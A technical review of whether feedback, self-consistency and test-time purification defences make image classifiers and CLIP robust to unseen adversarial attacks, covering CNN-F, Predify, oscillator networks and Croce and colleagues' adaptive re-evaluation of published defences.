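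Feedback can also appear to help because the feedforward baseline was neglected. *Predify* re-examined a predictive-coding network from 2018, whose developers had reported that feedback greatly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the feedforward baseline from about 60% to 70%. Adding normalisation layers brought it to an average of 72%, level with the feedback network, which did not benefit from the same layers. In reply to a reviewer, CNN-F's developers said that their baseline had the same normalisation as CNN-F, which removes one such concern.

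### Where the claim about unseen attacks came from

The team told reviewers that CNN-F "generalizes better to unseen attacks" and cited Figure 6(e) of their submission. In the published paper, Figure 6 is about image restoration instead. The first public version, from July 2020, has a separate figure with two plots under nearly the same description, and these are probably the evidence the team meant.

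For the first plot, Huang and colleagues trained both networks on Fashion-MNIST using FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, then tested them with PGD-40. For the second, they trained with PGD-40 at 0.3 and tested with PGD-40 at other budgets. CNN-F kept more accuracy in both cases.

Another result in that version is harder to interpret because the text and a plot's caption disagree. The text reports that on MNIST, CNN-F trained with PGD-7 generalised much better than the CNN to PGD-40. But the plot's caption describes training with PGD-40, which would make the training and test attacks the same. Even if the text is correct, the two attacks differed only in the number of steps.

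All these accuracies come from attacks on the first pass. The plots are therefore evidence that revision helps against an attacker who ignores it, but much weaker evidence that CNN-F withstands a stronger search for adversarial examples.

The CIFAR-10 results also come from an earlier algorithm, in which each iteration replaced the current features completely instead of moving them part of the way. The image could therefore influence later iterations only through the class scores and switches. The CIFAR-10 table includes no test in which the training and test budgets differ.

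In their slides, Huang and colleagues describe the same two plots under the heading "CNN-F generalizes better to different attacks" and conclude that feedback helps when training and test data have different distributions. Two L-infinity experiments are too narrow to support that conclusion. The plots cover the difference in distribution between FGSM and PGD images, but not the differences that arise when an attacker bends or recolours images.

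None of the four reviewers of the paper by Huang and colleagues asked what "unseen" meant, but some asked for tests that would have clarified the claim. Two wanted comparisons with networks designed to be robust, and one asked whether an attacker could design an attack specifically for CNN-F. The published end-to-end tests partly answer the last question, but the SPSA results suggest that a better attack is possible.

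The reviewer most critical of the robustness tests objected to the small datasets and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. After discussion, that reviewer agreed with the others that this criticism had been too harsh and raised their score. Three reviewers supported acceptance and one favoured marginal rejection.

The reviewers mainly disputed a different claim, that CNN-F resembles the visual cortex of primates. Huang and colleagues had tested this using Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares a network's activity with recordings from monkeys' brains, and their corrected results reversed one of the original findings. The meta-reviewer required them to fix this and called the overall evaluation "not particularly compelling as a general model of object recognition", in contrast to the narrower case for CNN-F as a way to resist attacks. The paper was accepted mainly because its idea was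 new, so its acceptance isn't strong evidence that the reviewers endorsed the claim about unseen attacks.

### Adding predictive feedback to a trained network

*Predify* isolates the effect of feedback better because it adds feedback to an already trained network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The team divided each of two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, into a series of blocks, then used unaltered images to train extra connections that reconstruct each block's input from its output.

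When the network classifies an image, it makes an ordinary forward pass and then updates the activity of every block repeatedly:

$$e_n(t+1)=\beta f_n(t+1)+\lambda d_n(t)+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t)-\alpha\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}(t)$$

Here eₙ is the activity of block n, fₙ is what the block computes from the activity below it, and dₙ is the prediction from the block above. The third term preserves some of the current activity. In the last term, ε is the error in reconstructing the activity below, and subtracting its gradient changes eₙ to reduce that error. The default weights are 0.8 for β, 0.1 for λ and 0.01 for α.

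These weights keep the network close to the image. Suppose the forward value of one feature is 1.0 and the prediction from above is 0.6, and both stay fixed. Ignoring the small last term, the first update gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.96. Further updates settle at about 0.956, a ninth of the way to the prediction. CNN-F's update has no term that keeps returning to the image, so with a fixed prediction and enough iterations the feature would reach the prediction. Feedback is therefore less likely to lead *Predify* to a wrong answer, but it can also correct less.

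The measurements on noisy images fit this. At a noise level of 0.5, the reconstruction error of the VGG16 version fell from 0.518 to 0.485 over 15 updates. The error for unaltered images was 0.224 before any updates, so feedback removed about a ninth of the error the noise had added. In the EfficientNetB0 version, feedback removed about one per cent.

| Random noise level | VGG16, before feedback | VGG16, after 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, before feedback | EfficientNetB0, after 15 updates |
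|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

Feedback improved the EfficientNetB0 version's accuracy most under heavy noise, by up to 6.6 points, but reduced it under light noise and on unaltered images. The feedback connections had not been trained on noisy images, so these gains support the idea that a model of clean data can correct some unfamiliar changes.

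The evidence that feedback generalises is weaker across different kinds of image change. On ImageNet-C, a collection of images with 19 types of corruption, the default feedback weights helped against four types of added noise but didn't improve the overall score. Tuning the weights on Gaussian noise did improve it. The researchers had more trouble with ResNets. Feedback reliably helped when they tuned its weights separately for each type of noise, but they struggled to find one set that worked for all types. A defender can't tune the weights for an unknown attack, so needing separate weights directly limits generalisation, even for noise that isn't optimised to fool the network.

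*Predify* ran its adversarial tests on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly before feedback and after every update, so changes in ordinary accuracy did not affect the comparison. Each attack had to make the network choose a particular wrong label, which stayed the same regardless of the number of updates.

The team used three attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated gradient steps and was run with L-infinity limits. Random PGD starts from a random nearby image and was run with L2 limits. HopSkipJump uses only the network's chosen label, not gradients, and was run on 100 images with the EfficientNetB0 version. On average, these attacks succeeded less often as the number of updates increased, though the trend reversed at some attack budgets. The attacker needed only a slightly larger change to fool the network after feedback.

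The comparison appears to use new attacks for each number of updates, which is fairer than attacking only the first pass. HopSkipJump is particularly useful because approximate gradients can't distort its results, although 100 images is a small sample. The networks hadn't trained on any attacks, so all three attacks were unseen, but all three made only small pixel changes. The team acknowledge that both networks remain far from the best adversarial defences and suggest combining their method with adversarial training. They found a small improvement over an undefended network, which can't show that feedback generalises better than adversarial training.

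### Which part of the feedback helps?

In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) separately examined the second and fourth terms in *Predify*'s update, which are the prediction from the layer above and the correction for reconstruction errors. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and froze its connections. They then used an optimiser to set the weight of each term on noisy images.

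The optimiser gave more weight to both the prediction from above and the error correction as the noise increased. The resulting network was more accurate on noisy images than four feedforward networks, three of which were larger. The larger networks control for the possibility that feedback connections help only by adding parameters. Removing the prediction from above reduced accuracy under heavy noise, particularly Gaussian noise.

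For the adversarial tests, Alamia and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the results don't come from a network that had tuned its own feedback. They unrolled every network for ten updates and attacked the unrolled networks with BIM and random PGD, both with L-infinity limits. The attacks therefore targeted the full recurrent computation. The feedforward network was unrolled too, but it repeated its ordinary pass at each update. They measured the median size of the change needed to fool each network, rather than choosing one perturbation budget.

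It took larger changes to fool networks with a strong prediction from above than to fool the feedforward network. In one of these networks, the forward signal, the prediction and the current activity each had a weight of one-third. If the forward signal and the prediction stay fixed, the activity settles halfway between them, which would turn the 1.0 in the earlier example into 0.8. This is a much stronger correction than *Predify*'s default.

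Error correction did not improve robustness. A network with an error-correction term but no predictions from higher layers was about as easy to fool as the feedforward network, and adding the term to networks that did have such predictions made them slightly less robust. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the error signal emphasises the attacker's changes. The network calculates reconstruction errors by comparing its predictions with the attacked image, so reducing those errors can make it represent the attack more faithfully.

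This finding qualifies the general argument for feedback. A mismatch between a prediction and an image can be a warning, but the network's response still depends on which of the two it gives more weight. The error-correction term favours the image, which is sensible for an unusual photograph but harmful for an attacked one. The same experiment also separates random noise from attacks, because the optimiser increased error correction under noise even though error correction gave no protection against an adversary.

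These tests are among the clearest on how feedback works, but they leave doubts about how strong a defence it is. Both attacks rely on gradients, which repeated updates can make less useful. Alamia and colleagues did not include a gradient-free attack or compare the networks with an adversarially trained one. They also used only L-infinity perturbations. Because the networks were trained without any attacks, every attack was unseen, but the results don't show whether an adversarially trained network with feedback would resist a family of attacks withheld from its training.

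### Oscillating units and predictive training

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) claim much larger gains without training on attacks. Their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), combines a recurrent network with training that encourages consistent predictions from different views of an image. OPL does not have generative feedback like CNN-F's, but it belongs in this comparison because its units repeatedly adjust to one another while the network processes an image, and because its first stage of training uses agreement between views.

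The units are artificial Kuramoto oscillators, named after a mathematical model of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step. Each is an arrow of length one that can rotate. In simplified notation, the arrow x for unit k changes at the rate:

$$\dot{x}_k=\Omega_k x_k+\operatorname{Proj}_{x_k}\Big(c_k+\sum_j J_{kj}x_j\Big)$$

The first term gives the unit its own rotation. Inside the brackets, c is a signal derived from the image and J contains learned weights that determine how neighbouring units influence this unit. The projection keeps only the part of this combined influence that turns the arrow, since the arrow's length can't change.

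The main experiments use two dimensions, so an arrow can be described by an angle. Suppose the combined pull on a unit has strength 1 and points to 0°, but an attack has turned the unit to 40°. The force turning it back towards 0° is sin 40°, or about 0.64, so the unit tends to realign with its neighbours. Habibi and colleagues argue that such coupling can stop a disturbance to a few units from growing. But an L-infinity attack can change every pixel. If it also turns the neighbours and the image signal to 40°, the combined pull holds the unit at the wrong angle, much as feedback can settle on a wrong but self-consistent label.

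The network first trains with a method called X-PhiNet, learning to predict the representation of one altered version of an image from that of another. It then learns to classify labelled images. Each stage lasts 400 epochs, and neither includes adversarial images. The main network has three blocks of oscillators, and each block has three update steps.

Because the oscillators start at random angles, the same image can produce different outputs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It averages each gradient over several random starts (20 here), a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Without averaging, the attacker might optimise against one set of angles and then face another. These attacks target the output of the full network, including its oscillator updates.

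OPL kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure had a spread of 0.76 points over independently trained models. Habibi and colleagues compare it with 71.29% for DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classifying it. Tack and colleagues' consistency-trained ResNet kept 48.6% on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack. The protocols and networks differ, so these figures can't properly rank the defences, but OPL's result would be remarkable for any defence, especially one that has never trained on an attack.

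The team also tested the oscillating network and predictive training separately. Without predictive training, the network kept 64.98%, so predictive training added 11.65 points. An ordinary ResNet with the same predictive training kept almost none of its accuracy. Training for consistency between views was therefore not enough on its own, and most of the measured robustness came from the recurrent architecture.

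The quality of the attack is therefore critical. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, the gradient-free Square Attack, and a transfer attack from a ResNet-50. These are sensible checks for gradient masking. The transfer attack is the least informative, because a ResNet-50 works very differently from a network of oscillators.

Increasing each oscillator from two dimensions to four improved accuracy on unaltered images but sharply reduced robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a narrow range of dynamics. The drop could also occur if the attacks were good at finding adversarial examples for the four-dimensional network but poor at finding them for the two-dimensional one. Researchers could test this by creating adversarial images on the four-dimensional network and trying them on the two-dimensional one. These networks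 are far more alike than either is to a ResNet-50, so a high success rate would suggest that the original attack on the two-dimensional network had missed adversarial examples.

Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by retrying. An altered image that fools the network on one in five random starts will usually fail on a single attempt, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Fixing the initial angles removes this problem and makes standard attacks easier to apply. The team also evaluated these deterministic versions, and an independent attack would naturally start with them.

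As with CNN-F and *Predify*, the adversarial tests of OPL limit the size of pixel changes, here measured by the L-infinity or L2 norm. OPL was trained without attacks, so attacks under both norms are unseen. The tests on random corruptions broaden the evidence somewhat, but no attacker optimised those corruptions against the network. A test with the core attacks of ImageNet-UA, adapted to CIFAR-10 and run through all the oscillator updates, would show whether OPL's robustness extends to images that an attacker has bent, recoloured or partly covered.

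## Independent attacks on image classifiers that correct themselves at test time

The teams that built CNN-F, *Predify* and OPL also chose the attacks used to test them. Croce and colleagues instead attacked nine test-time defences that other researchers had published, and adapted the attack to each one. Four of the nine represent the main ways of using self-consistency at test time, and their developers expected all four to work against a wide range of attacks.

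### Four ways to correct an image or its features

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, "purify" each image before classifying it. They rely on a loss that needs no correct label, so the system can calculate it for any image it receives. In their best version for CIFAR-10, the loss is the squared distance between the class scores for the image and those for a flipped and cropped copy:

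$$L_{\text{aux}}(x)=\lVert f(a_1(x))-f(a_2(x))\rVert_2^2$$

Here f gives the class scores, and a₁ and a₂ produce the two versions of the image. Suppose one version scores 1 for "ship" and 3 for "truck", while the other scores 2.5 and 1.5. The loss is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The purifier changes the pixels in five steps like those of PGD, except that they lower the loss instead of raising it. It repeats this for a range of limits on the size of the change and keeps the smallest limit that gives the lowest loss. As in the shoe-and-bag example, the two versions can agree on a wrong answer.

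The purifier limits the L-infinity norm of its changes, but accuracy rose under L2 attacks too. Shi and colleagues conclude that the defence "is not restricted to this specific type of attack". Their ResNet-18 kept 51.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 42.11% for an adversarially trained network. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small L2 change that fools the model, their ResNet-18 kept 73.95% and the adversarially trained network 3.14%.

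*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) uses a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. A small network, trained on unaltered images, calculates these features from the classifier's last hidden layer. Attacks on the classifier tend to raise this loss too, even though the attacker didn't target it. The defence therefore searches for 40 steps for a change to the image that lowers the loss. This change can be up to twice as large as the attacker's is allowed to be.

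Mao and colleagues argue that "the defense will generalize to unseen adversarial attacks" because this reversal doesn't rely on adversarial training. However, all six CIFAR-10 networks they added it to had already been adversarially trained. They also prove that the reversal raises an upper limit on accuracy, but a classifier can have a higher limit without being more accurate, and the proof assumes that the reversal restores the correct contrastive labels.

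In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) correct the activations inside the network. For each layer, they learn a compressed description of the activations that unaltered images produce. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. At test time, the system adds corrections to each layer's activations, chosen to minimise the total reconstruction error with a penalty for large corrections. Chen and colleagues say that the method "does not require prior information of the perturbation".

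They also calculate how much of an attack the correction removes in a simplified network, whose layers are linear and preserve lengths. Let z∥ be the part of the attacker's change that lies in the directions the compressed description retains, and z⊥ the rest. After t layers, the squared distance between the corrected activations and those of the unaltered image is:

$$\alpha^{2t}\lVert z^{\perp}\rVert_2^2+\lVert z^{\parallel}\rVert_2^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{1+c}$$

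The constant c sets the penalty on large corrections. With c = 0.25, α is 0.2. If z⊥ has length 3 and z∥ has length 1, the squared distance starts at 10, then falls to 1.36 after one layer and to about 1.01 after two. The correction removes nearly all of z⊥, but adding layers never removes any of z∥. Chen and colleagues assume that adversarial changes lie mostly in z⊥. That may be true when the attacker ignores the defence, but an attacker who knows about it can put the whole change into z∥.

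*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer in front of a trained classifier. The classifier labels the image, and the layer alters the image to raise the classifier's confidence in that label. The classifier's answer for the altered image is the final output. The layer needs no training and takes two steps of 0.15 per pixel, so it can change a pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual attack budget of 8/255. Alfarra and colleagues hypothesise that the better the layer is at raising confidence, the more robust the classifier will be "against all attacks".

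### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and colleagues tested each defence on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks and compared it with the static model it was built on. The attack budget was 2/255 for activation correction and 8/255 for all the other defences.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Static model | Time per image, relative to static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between augmentations (Shi) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
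| Contrastive reversal (Mao) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary layer (Alfarra) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Activation correction (Chen), 2/255 | 34.5% (50% in the original paper) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Croce and colleagues obtained the 34.5% accuracy for activation correction when they repeated the original test. They had no trained network to download and some settings were undocumented, so they trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that roughly matched the paper. Their results may therefore differ somewhat from the original network's, but the fall from 34.5% to 5.6% on the same network is too large for that to matter much.

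The two defences built on networks without adversarial training lost almost all their apparent robustness. The other two gave no improvement over their static models. For contrastive reversal, the difference of one percentage point is too small to be good evidence that the correction does harm. However, accuracy fell further, to 56.4%, when the evaluators fixed the random choice of augmentations.

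Croce and colleagues also made a compromise in testing contrastive reversal, reducing the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one processor. This may have weakened the defence, but when they repeated the original test with AutoAttack, the smaller batch gave 67.0% accuracy, close to the published 67.79%. The published code takes the "different" images for the contrastive loss from the batch that the attacker supplies, and they let the attacker alter every image in it. They also wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the reversal no longer improved on the static model, even under attacks that did not take the reversal into account. The published gain may therefore have depended on using other attacked images for comparison.

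Results for the remaining five defences were similar. Five of the nine used a static model that was already robust on CIFAR-10, and none improved on it. The other four raised accuracy from a low base, three of them by less than six points. AID-purifier, which alters images until a separate network no longer classes them as attacked, was the one partial exception, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It raised accuracy there from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%, and ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40% on the same data.

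### Why raising confidence cannot move the decision boundary

The anti-adversary layer fails for a reason that doesn't depend on the attack. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the layer alters the image to make "truck" more probable, so the classifier still labels it "truck". The defended classifier therefore gives every image the same label as the original classifier does, and any image that fools the original also fools the defended one.

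In the earlier ship-and-truck example, the original picture of a ship scored +2 and the attacked picture scored −2.8. The layer changes every pixel value by 0.3 in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its current answer. This moves the score by 0.3 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 46 (again ignoring the limits on pixel values). The original picture now scores about +48 and is still classified as a ship, while the attacked picture scores about −49 and is still misclassified as a truck.

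This makes the classifier harder to attack by some methods without making it more robust. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a score of +48 gives "ship" a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A small change to the pixels leaves it at 1, so an attacker who queries the probability can't tell whether the change helped. A gradient calculated from the rounded probability is zero. This is called gradient masking, but it also hinders attacks that use the classifier's confidence instead of gradients.

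The original results fit this explanation. On a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, the layer raised accuracy from 66.2% to 80.7% under Square Attack, which queries the class scores. Under FAB, it raised accuracy from 60.98% to 87.06%, close to the network's 88.25% on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues then used RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer.

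Even that figure is too high. When the evaluators made adversarial images using the static network and tested the defended one on them, both networks' accuracy fell to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had themselves measured 60.53% accuracy for the static network under AutoAttack, and the images that fooled it should also fool the defended network.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that images which fool the base classifier also fool theirs, but they call an attacker who exploits this the "least realistic" kind, because many commercial services keep their models secret. RayS weakens that argument because it needs only the model's answers. Alfarra and colleagues also prove that SimBA, a simple query-based attack, needs more queries against their defence or fails altogether. The proof assumes that the layer moves the image along the direction SimBA is testing, so that it partly or fully cancels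 each step. It therefore shows that adversarial images are harder to find with SimBA, but not that there are fewer of them.

A defence can avoid this limitation by lowering confidence in the first answer, which can change the label and so move the decision boundary. Another of the nine defences, by Wu, Pan and colleagues, does this on the theory that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones, but it didn't help. Its strongest static model kept 63.0% accuracy without the defence and 61.0% with it.

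### Why the original tests gave higher figures

The original figures for three of the four main defences came from transfer attacks, in which the developers made adversarial images using the static model and then tested the defended model on them. Like the first-pass attack on CNN-F, these attacks did not account for the correction, so the correction could easily undo some of the damage.

Transfer is especially weak evidence when the attack is designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack tends to leave an image just across the decision boundary, where almost any correction might push it back. In Chen and colleagues' tests, raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy under PGD from 50% to 11%, but accuracy under Carlini–Wagner went from 75% to 76%, which suggests that the attack wasn't using the larger budget.

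The anti-adversary layer needed the opposite test, a transfer attack from the undefended classifier. Its developers attacked the defended classifier directly, where confidence was nearly flat, and left transfer attacks out of their main results. Transfer would have been one of the strongest attacks available, because the defended and undefended classifiers share a decision boundary. Neither direct nor transfer attacks are reliable on their own, so a sound evaluation has to include both.

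#### Unperturbed images in the results

AutoAttack caused a less obvious problem. It is designed to count how often a model fails, so by default it returns the original image when it can't fool the model or the model was already wrong. This doesn't affect the static model's score, but in a transfer test the defended model then receives many unaltered images.

In the study by Mao and colleagues, the static version of the best network withstood AutoAttack on 60.22% of images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so at least six in ten of the "attacked" images that reached the full defence were unaltered. A failed attack usually leaves an image nearer the decision boundary, where the correction itself might push it into the wrong class. Returning the original removes that risk, while every successful attack that the correction happens to undo still counts in the defence's favour.

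This explains why, in their results, AutoAttack was the strongest attack on the static network but the weakest on the defended one, which kept 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under Carlini–Wagner. The widely advertised gain of more than 7.5 points was measured under AutoAttack alone. Under 50-step PGD, the same network gained 2.3 points. When Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging version of every image, whether or not it had fooled the static model, the defended network's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Attacking the full defence lowered it to 58.4%.

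The same default setting made SODEF, another of the nine, look helpful when it slightly reduced accuracy under attack. SODEF passes image features through a layer designed to settle into stable states. Its static model kept 53.9% accuracy. SODEF appeared to raise this to 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack, but it kept only 52.2% on the most damaging images.

#### Gradients through the correction

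An attacker who targets the full defence has to know how changing the original pixels will affect the classifier's answer after correction. This is difficult to calculate through many steps. Over 40 steps, the effect of a small change falls to about 0.01% of its original size if each step shrinks it by 20%, and grows nearly 1,500-fold if each step enlarges it by 20%.

The evaluators often got around this with rough approximations. For activation correction, they treated the corrections as fixed numbers and calculated the gradient of the final pass only. This lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with the original 20-step PGD, and to 5.6% with APGD, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD. The attacker only needs the final answer to be wrong, whatever the corrections are. Chen and colleagues had argued that such attacks were impractical, partly because they believed the attacker would have to make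 the corrections vanish.

To attack purification by agreement, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images that the purifier produces, instead of using only the last one. This pushed the whole sequence of images towards a wrong label. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%. In the original tests, single-step FGSM had done slightly more damage than 20-step PGD, a small warning sign that the search was poor.

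#### Attacks that knew the defence but didn't target its output

Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues did test attackers who knew about their defences. In both cases, the attacker looked for an image with a high classification loss and a low value of the self-consistency loss:

$$\max_{x_a}\; L_{\text{class}}(x_a,y)-\lambda\,L_{\text{aux}}(x_a)$$

If the self-consistency loss is already low, the correction should have nothing to repair. Larger values of λ put more weight on keeping this loss low and left less of the budget for causing a wrong answer. Both teams found that the attacker gained nothing overall, and Mao and colleagues called it a "lose-lose situation for the attacker". They then used λ = 0, an attack that ignores the defence, for the rest of their experiments.

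This formula mistakenly measures the classification loss before the correction. An attacker doesn't need to avoid the correction if the corrected image gets the wrong label, and can search for such cases by attacking the corrected image. When extra knowledge seems to make an attacker less successful, as with the end-to-end attack on CNN-F, the most likely explanation is that the attack was badly designed.

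### An informed attacker but a familiar norm

The re-evaluation of these four defences mainly tests whether each one survives an attacker who knows about it. It used only L-infinity perturbations, so it doesn't test whether the defences work against warped or recoloured images. How relevant it is to claims about unseen attacks depends on what each system was trained on.

The static networks underlying contrastive reversal and the anti-adversary layer had already been trained on L-infinity attacks. Only the attacker's knowledge or search method was new, so the results don't directly test generalisation to a new family of attacks. But they remove the main reason to expect it, because the correction didn't help even against attacks from the familiar family.

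The versions of purification by agreement and activation correction in the table had no adversarial training, so every attack was unseen. Their developers claimed that neither method needed a particular attack in training, but both failed against PGD, the most common attack family in the field. This is strong evidence against the general claim. One of the methods may work better against another family, but a defence that protects only against attacks less common than PGD would be of limited use.

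The original papers contain little evidence against this. Mao and colleagues tested L2 attacks on networks trained against L-infinity attacks, but these attacks still make only small changes to the pixels, measured by a different norm. Reversal raised the best-known semi-supervised network's accuracy under PGD from 42.07% to 44.47%. The attack did not account for the correction, so this small gain would probably disappear in a more careful test.

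These defences may still help against an attacker who doesn't know about them. For the ResNet-18 trained by Shi and colleagues, purification raised accuracy under PGD from 0.15% to 51.42%. That benefit lasts only if attackers keep using images made for an undefended model, which depends on the defence remaining unusual or secret.

*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) extends the same team's activation correction method and makes the broader claim that it can handle "a broad class of unforeseen perturbations". The extended method still trains the reconstruction on unaltered images, but also rewards it for preserving correct classification. The paper compares the method to computer chips that detect and correct their own manufacturing faults without knowing in advance what those faults will be. The comparison is helpful for random damage,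 but an attacker, unlike a manufacturing fault, can adapt to the repair mechanism. The re-evaluation covered only the 2021 version, so it did not test the extended method.

### Purification with a separate generative model

Diffusion purification is also claimed to work against unseen attacks, but it uses a separate image generator instead of the classifier's agreement with itself. It adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Croce and colleagues listed DiffPure, the best-known example, but didn't attack it. They did attack a similar defence by Yoon, Hwang and Lee, which adds noise, cleans the image in ten steps, and averages the classifier's answers over ten such attempts. The original test, which used approximate gradients, reported 69.71% accuracy at 8/255. Croce and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole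 process and averaged them over 200 random draws, which reduced accuracy to 33.7%. The static model's accuracy was 0.0%, so this was still by far the largest gain among the nine defences, and it suggests that a good generative model can provide some protection without training on attacks. But 33.7% is well below what adversarially trained networks achieve, and the attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower it further. The result doesn't measure DiffPure's robustness, but it is a good reason to examine high reported accuracies for similar methods carefully.

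### How to test the next defence

Croce and colleagues turned their experience into recommendations for anyone evaluating a test-time defence:

1. Transfer strong attacks from the static model and from other models, keeping the most damaging version of each image even if it didn't fool the model it came from.
2. Check that the defence beats its static model under attacks that use only class scores, such as Square Attack, and under attacks that use only labels, such as RayS.
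3. Attack the full defence with APGD, using several loss functions and restarts.
4. If the gradients are poor, try several approximations, including gradients from the intermediate steps of the correction.
5. If the defence is random, average over many runs or fix the random choices.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and treat it as suspect if it does less damage than a standard attack.

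No single method was best for all nine defences, so following one item on the list isn't enough. For example, a label-only attack exposed the weakness of the anti-adversary layer, while the attack on purification by agreement needed gradients from the defence's intermediate images. The list also doesn't cover attack families, so a developer who claims protection against a new family would need to repeat the listed steps for that family.

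Despite their results, Croce and colleagues consider test-time defences promising. A system that can adapt to each image has more freedom than one with fixed parameters, and earlier work had shown that such adaptation helps with natural changes such as blur and noise. They also suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if the attacker needs more of it than the defender.

Purification by agreement shows why that is hard to achieve. The evaluators count 110 forward and backward passes to purify one image, so an attack that runs the full purification 1,000 times needs about 110,000. That is a lot of computation, but the attacker needs it only for the images worth attacking, while the defender has to purify every incoming image, including the great majority that are unaltered.

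## Test-time consistency defences for vision-language models

Since 2025, several teams have applied test-time correction to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. The teams all use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training brings the embedding of an image close to that of its caption. To classify an image, a user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Adding a class requires only a new text, so CLIP can classify images from datasets it never trained on.

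CLIP is also very easy to attack. In *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) report that CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Adversarial training helps, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model and can reduce CLIP's accuracy across the wide range of tasks that makes it useful. The best adversarially trained version in their comparison had 28.8% accuracy under attack, but only 42.3% on unaltered images. A defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged avoids both problems.

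### Agreement between views and with text

Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC) builds on test-time counterattack (TTC), an earlier defence. TTC relies on the observation that small amounts of noise move the embedding of an attacked image unusually little, as if the attack had put it in a stable pocket. The defence changes the pixels to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. SCC adds a target for this push:

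1. It runs a short TTC counterattack on the image.
2. It makes flipped and noisy copies of the result and averages their class scores. This gives a provisional label and a "soft" text embedding, which is an average of the class texts weighted by their probabilities.
3. It returns to the image it received and searches for a new correction of up to 4/255 per pixel.
4. It makes two noisy views of the corrected image, one of them flipped, and answers from their average scores.

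The search in step 3 maximises:

$$\lambda\Big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),t_{\text{soft}}\big)-\max_{k\neq\hat y}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),t_k\big)\Big]+\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here f gives the image embedding, t_k is the text embedding for class k, ŷ is the provisional label and λ is 4. The bracket rewards similarity to the soft text embedding and penalises similarity to the closest rival class. The last term is TTC's original push.

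Suppose the copies give "dog" an average probability of 70% and "wolf" 30%. SCC sharpens these to about 84% and 16%, so the correction pulls the image mainly towards "dog". If the attack makes the copies favour "wolf" instead, the correction pulls towards "wolf", as in the shoe-and-bag example. Liu and colleagues prove that each small step widens the provisional label's lead, whether or not that label is right. They also prove that averaging several independent views reduces the variance of the predictions. But averaging doesn't remove the error if an attack shifts every view in the same direction.

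Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, SCC kept 51.7% accuracy on the 16 datasets, compared with 39.2% for TTC. At 4/255, SCC kept 27.9% and TTC 20.6%. Under a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack at 1/255, SCC kept 49.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 60.2%. On six further datasets of medical images, SCC raised the accuracy of BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, from almost zero to 34.0%, while TTC raised it to 10.6%.

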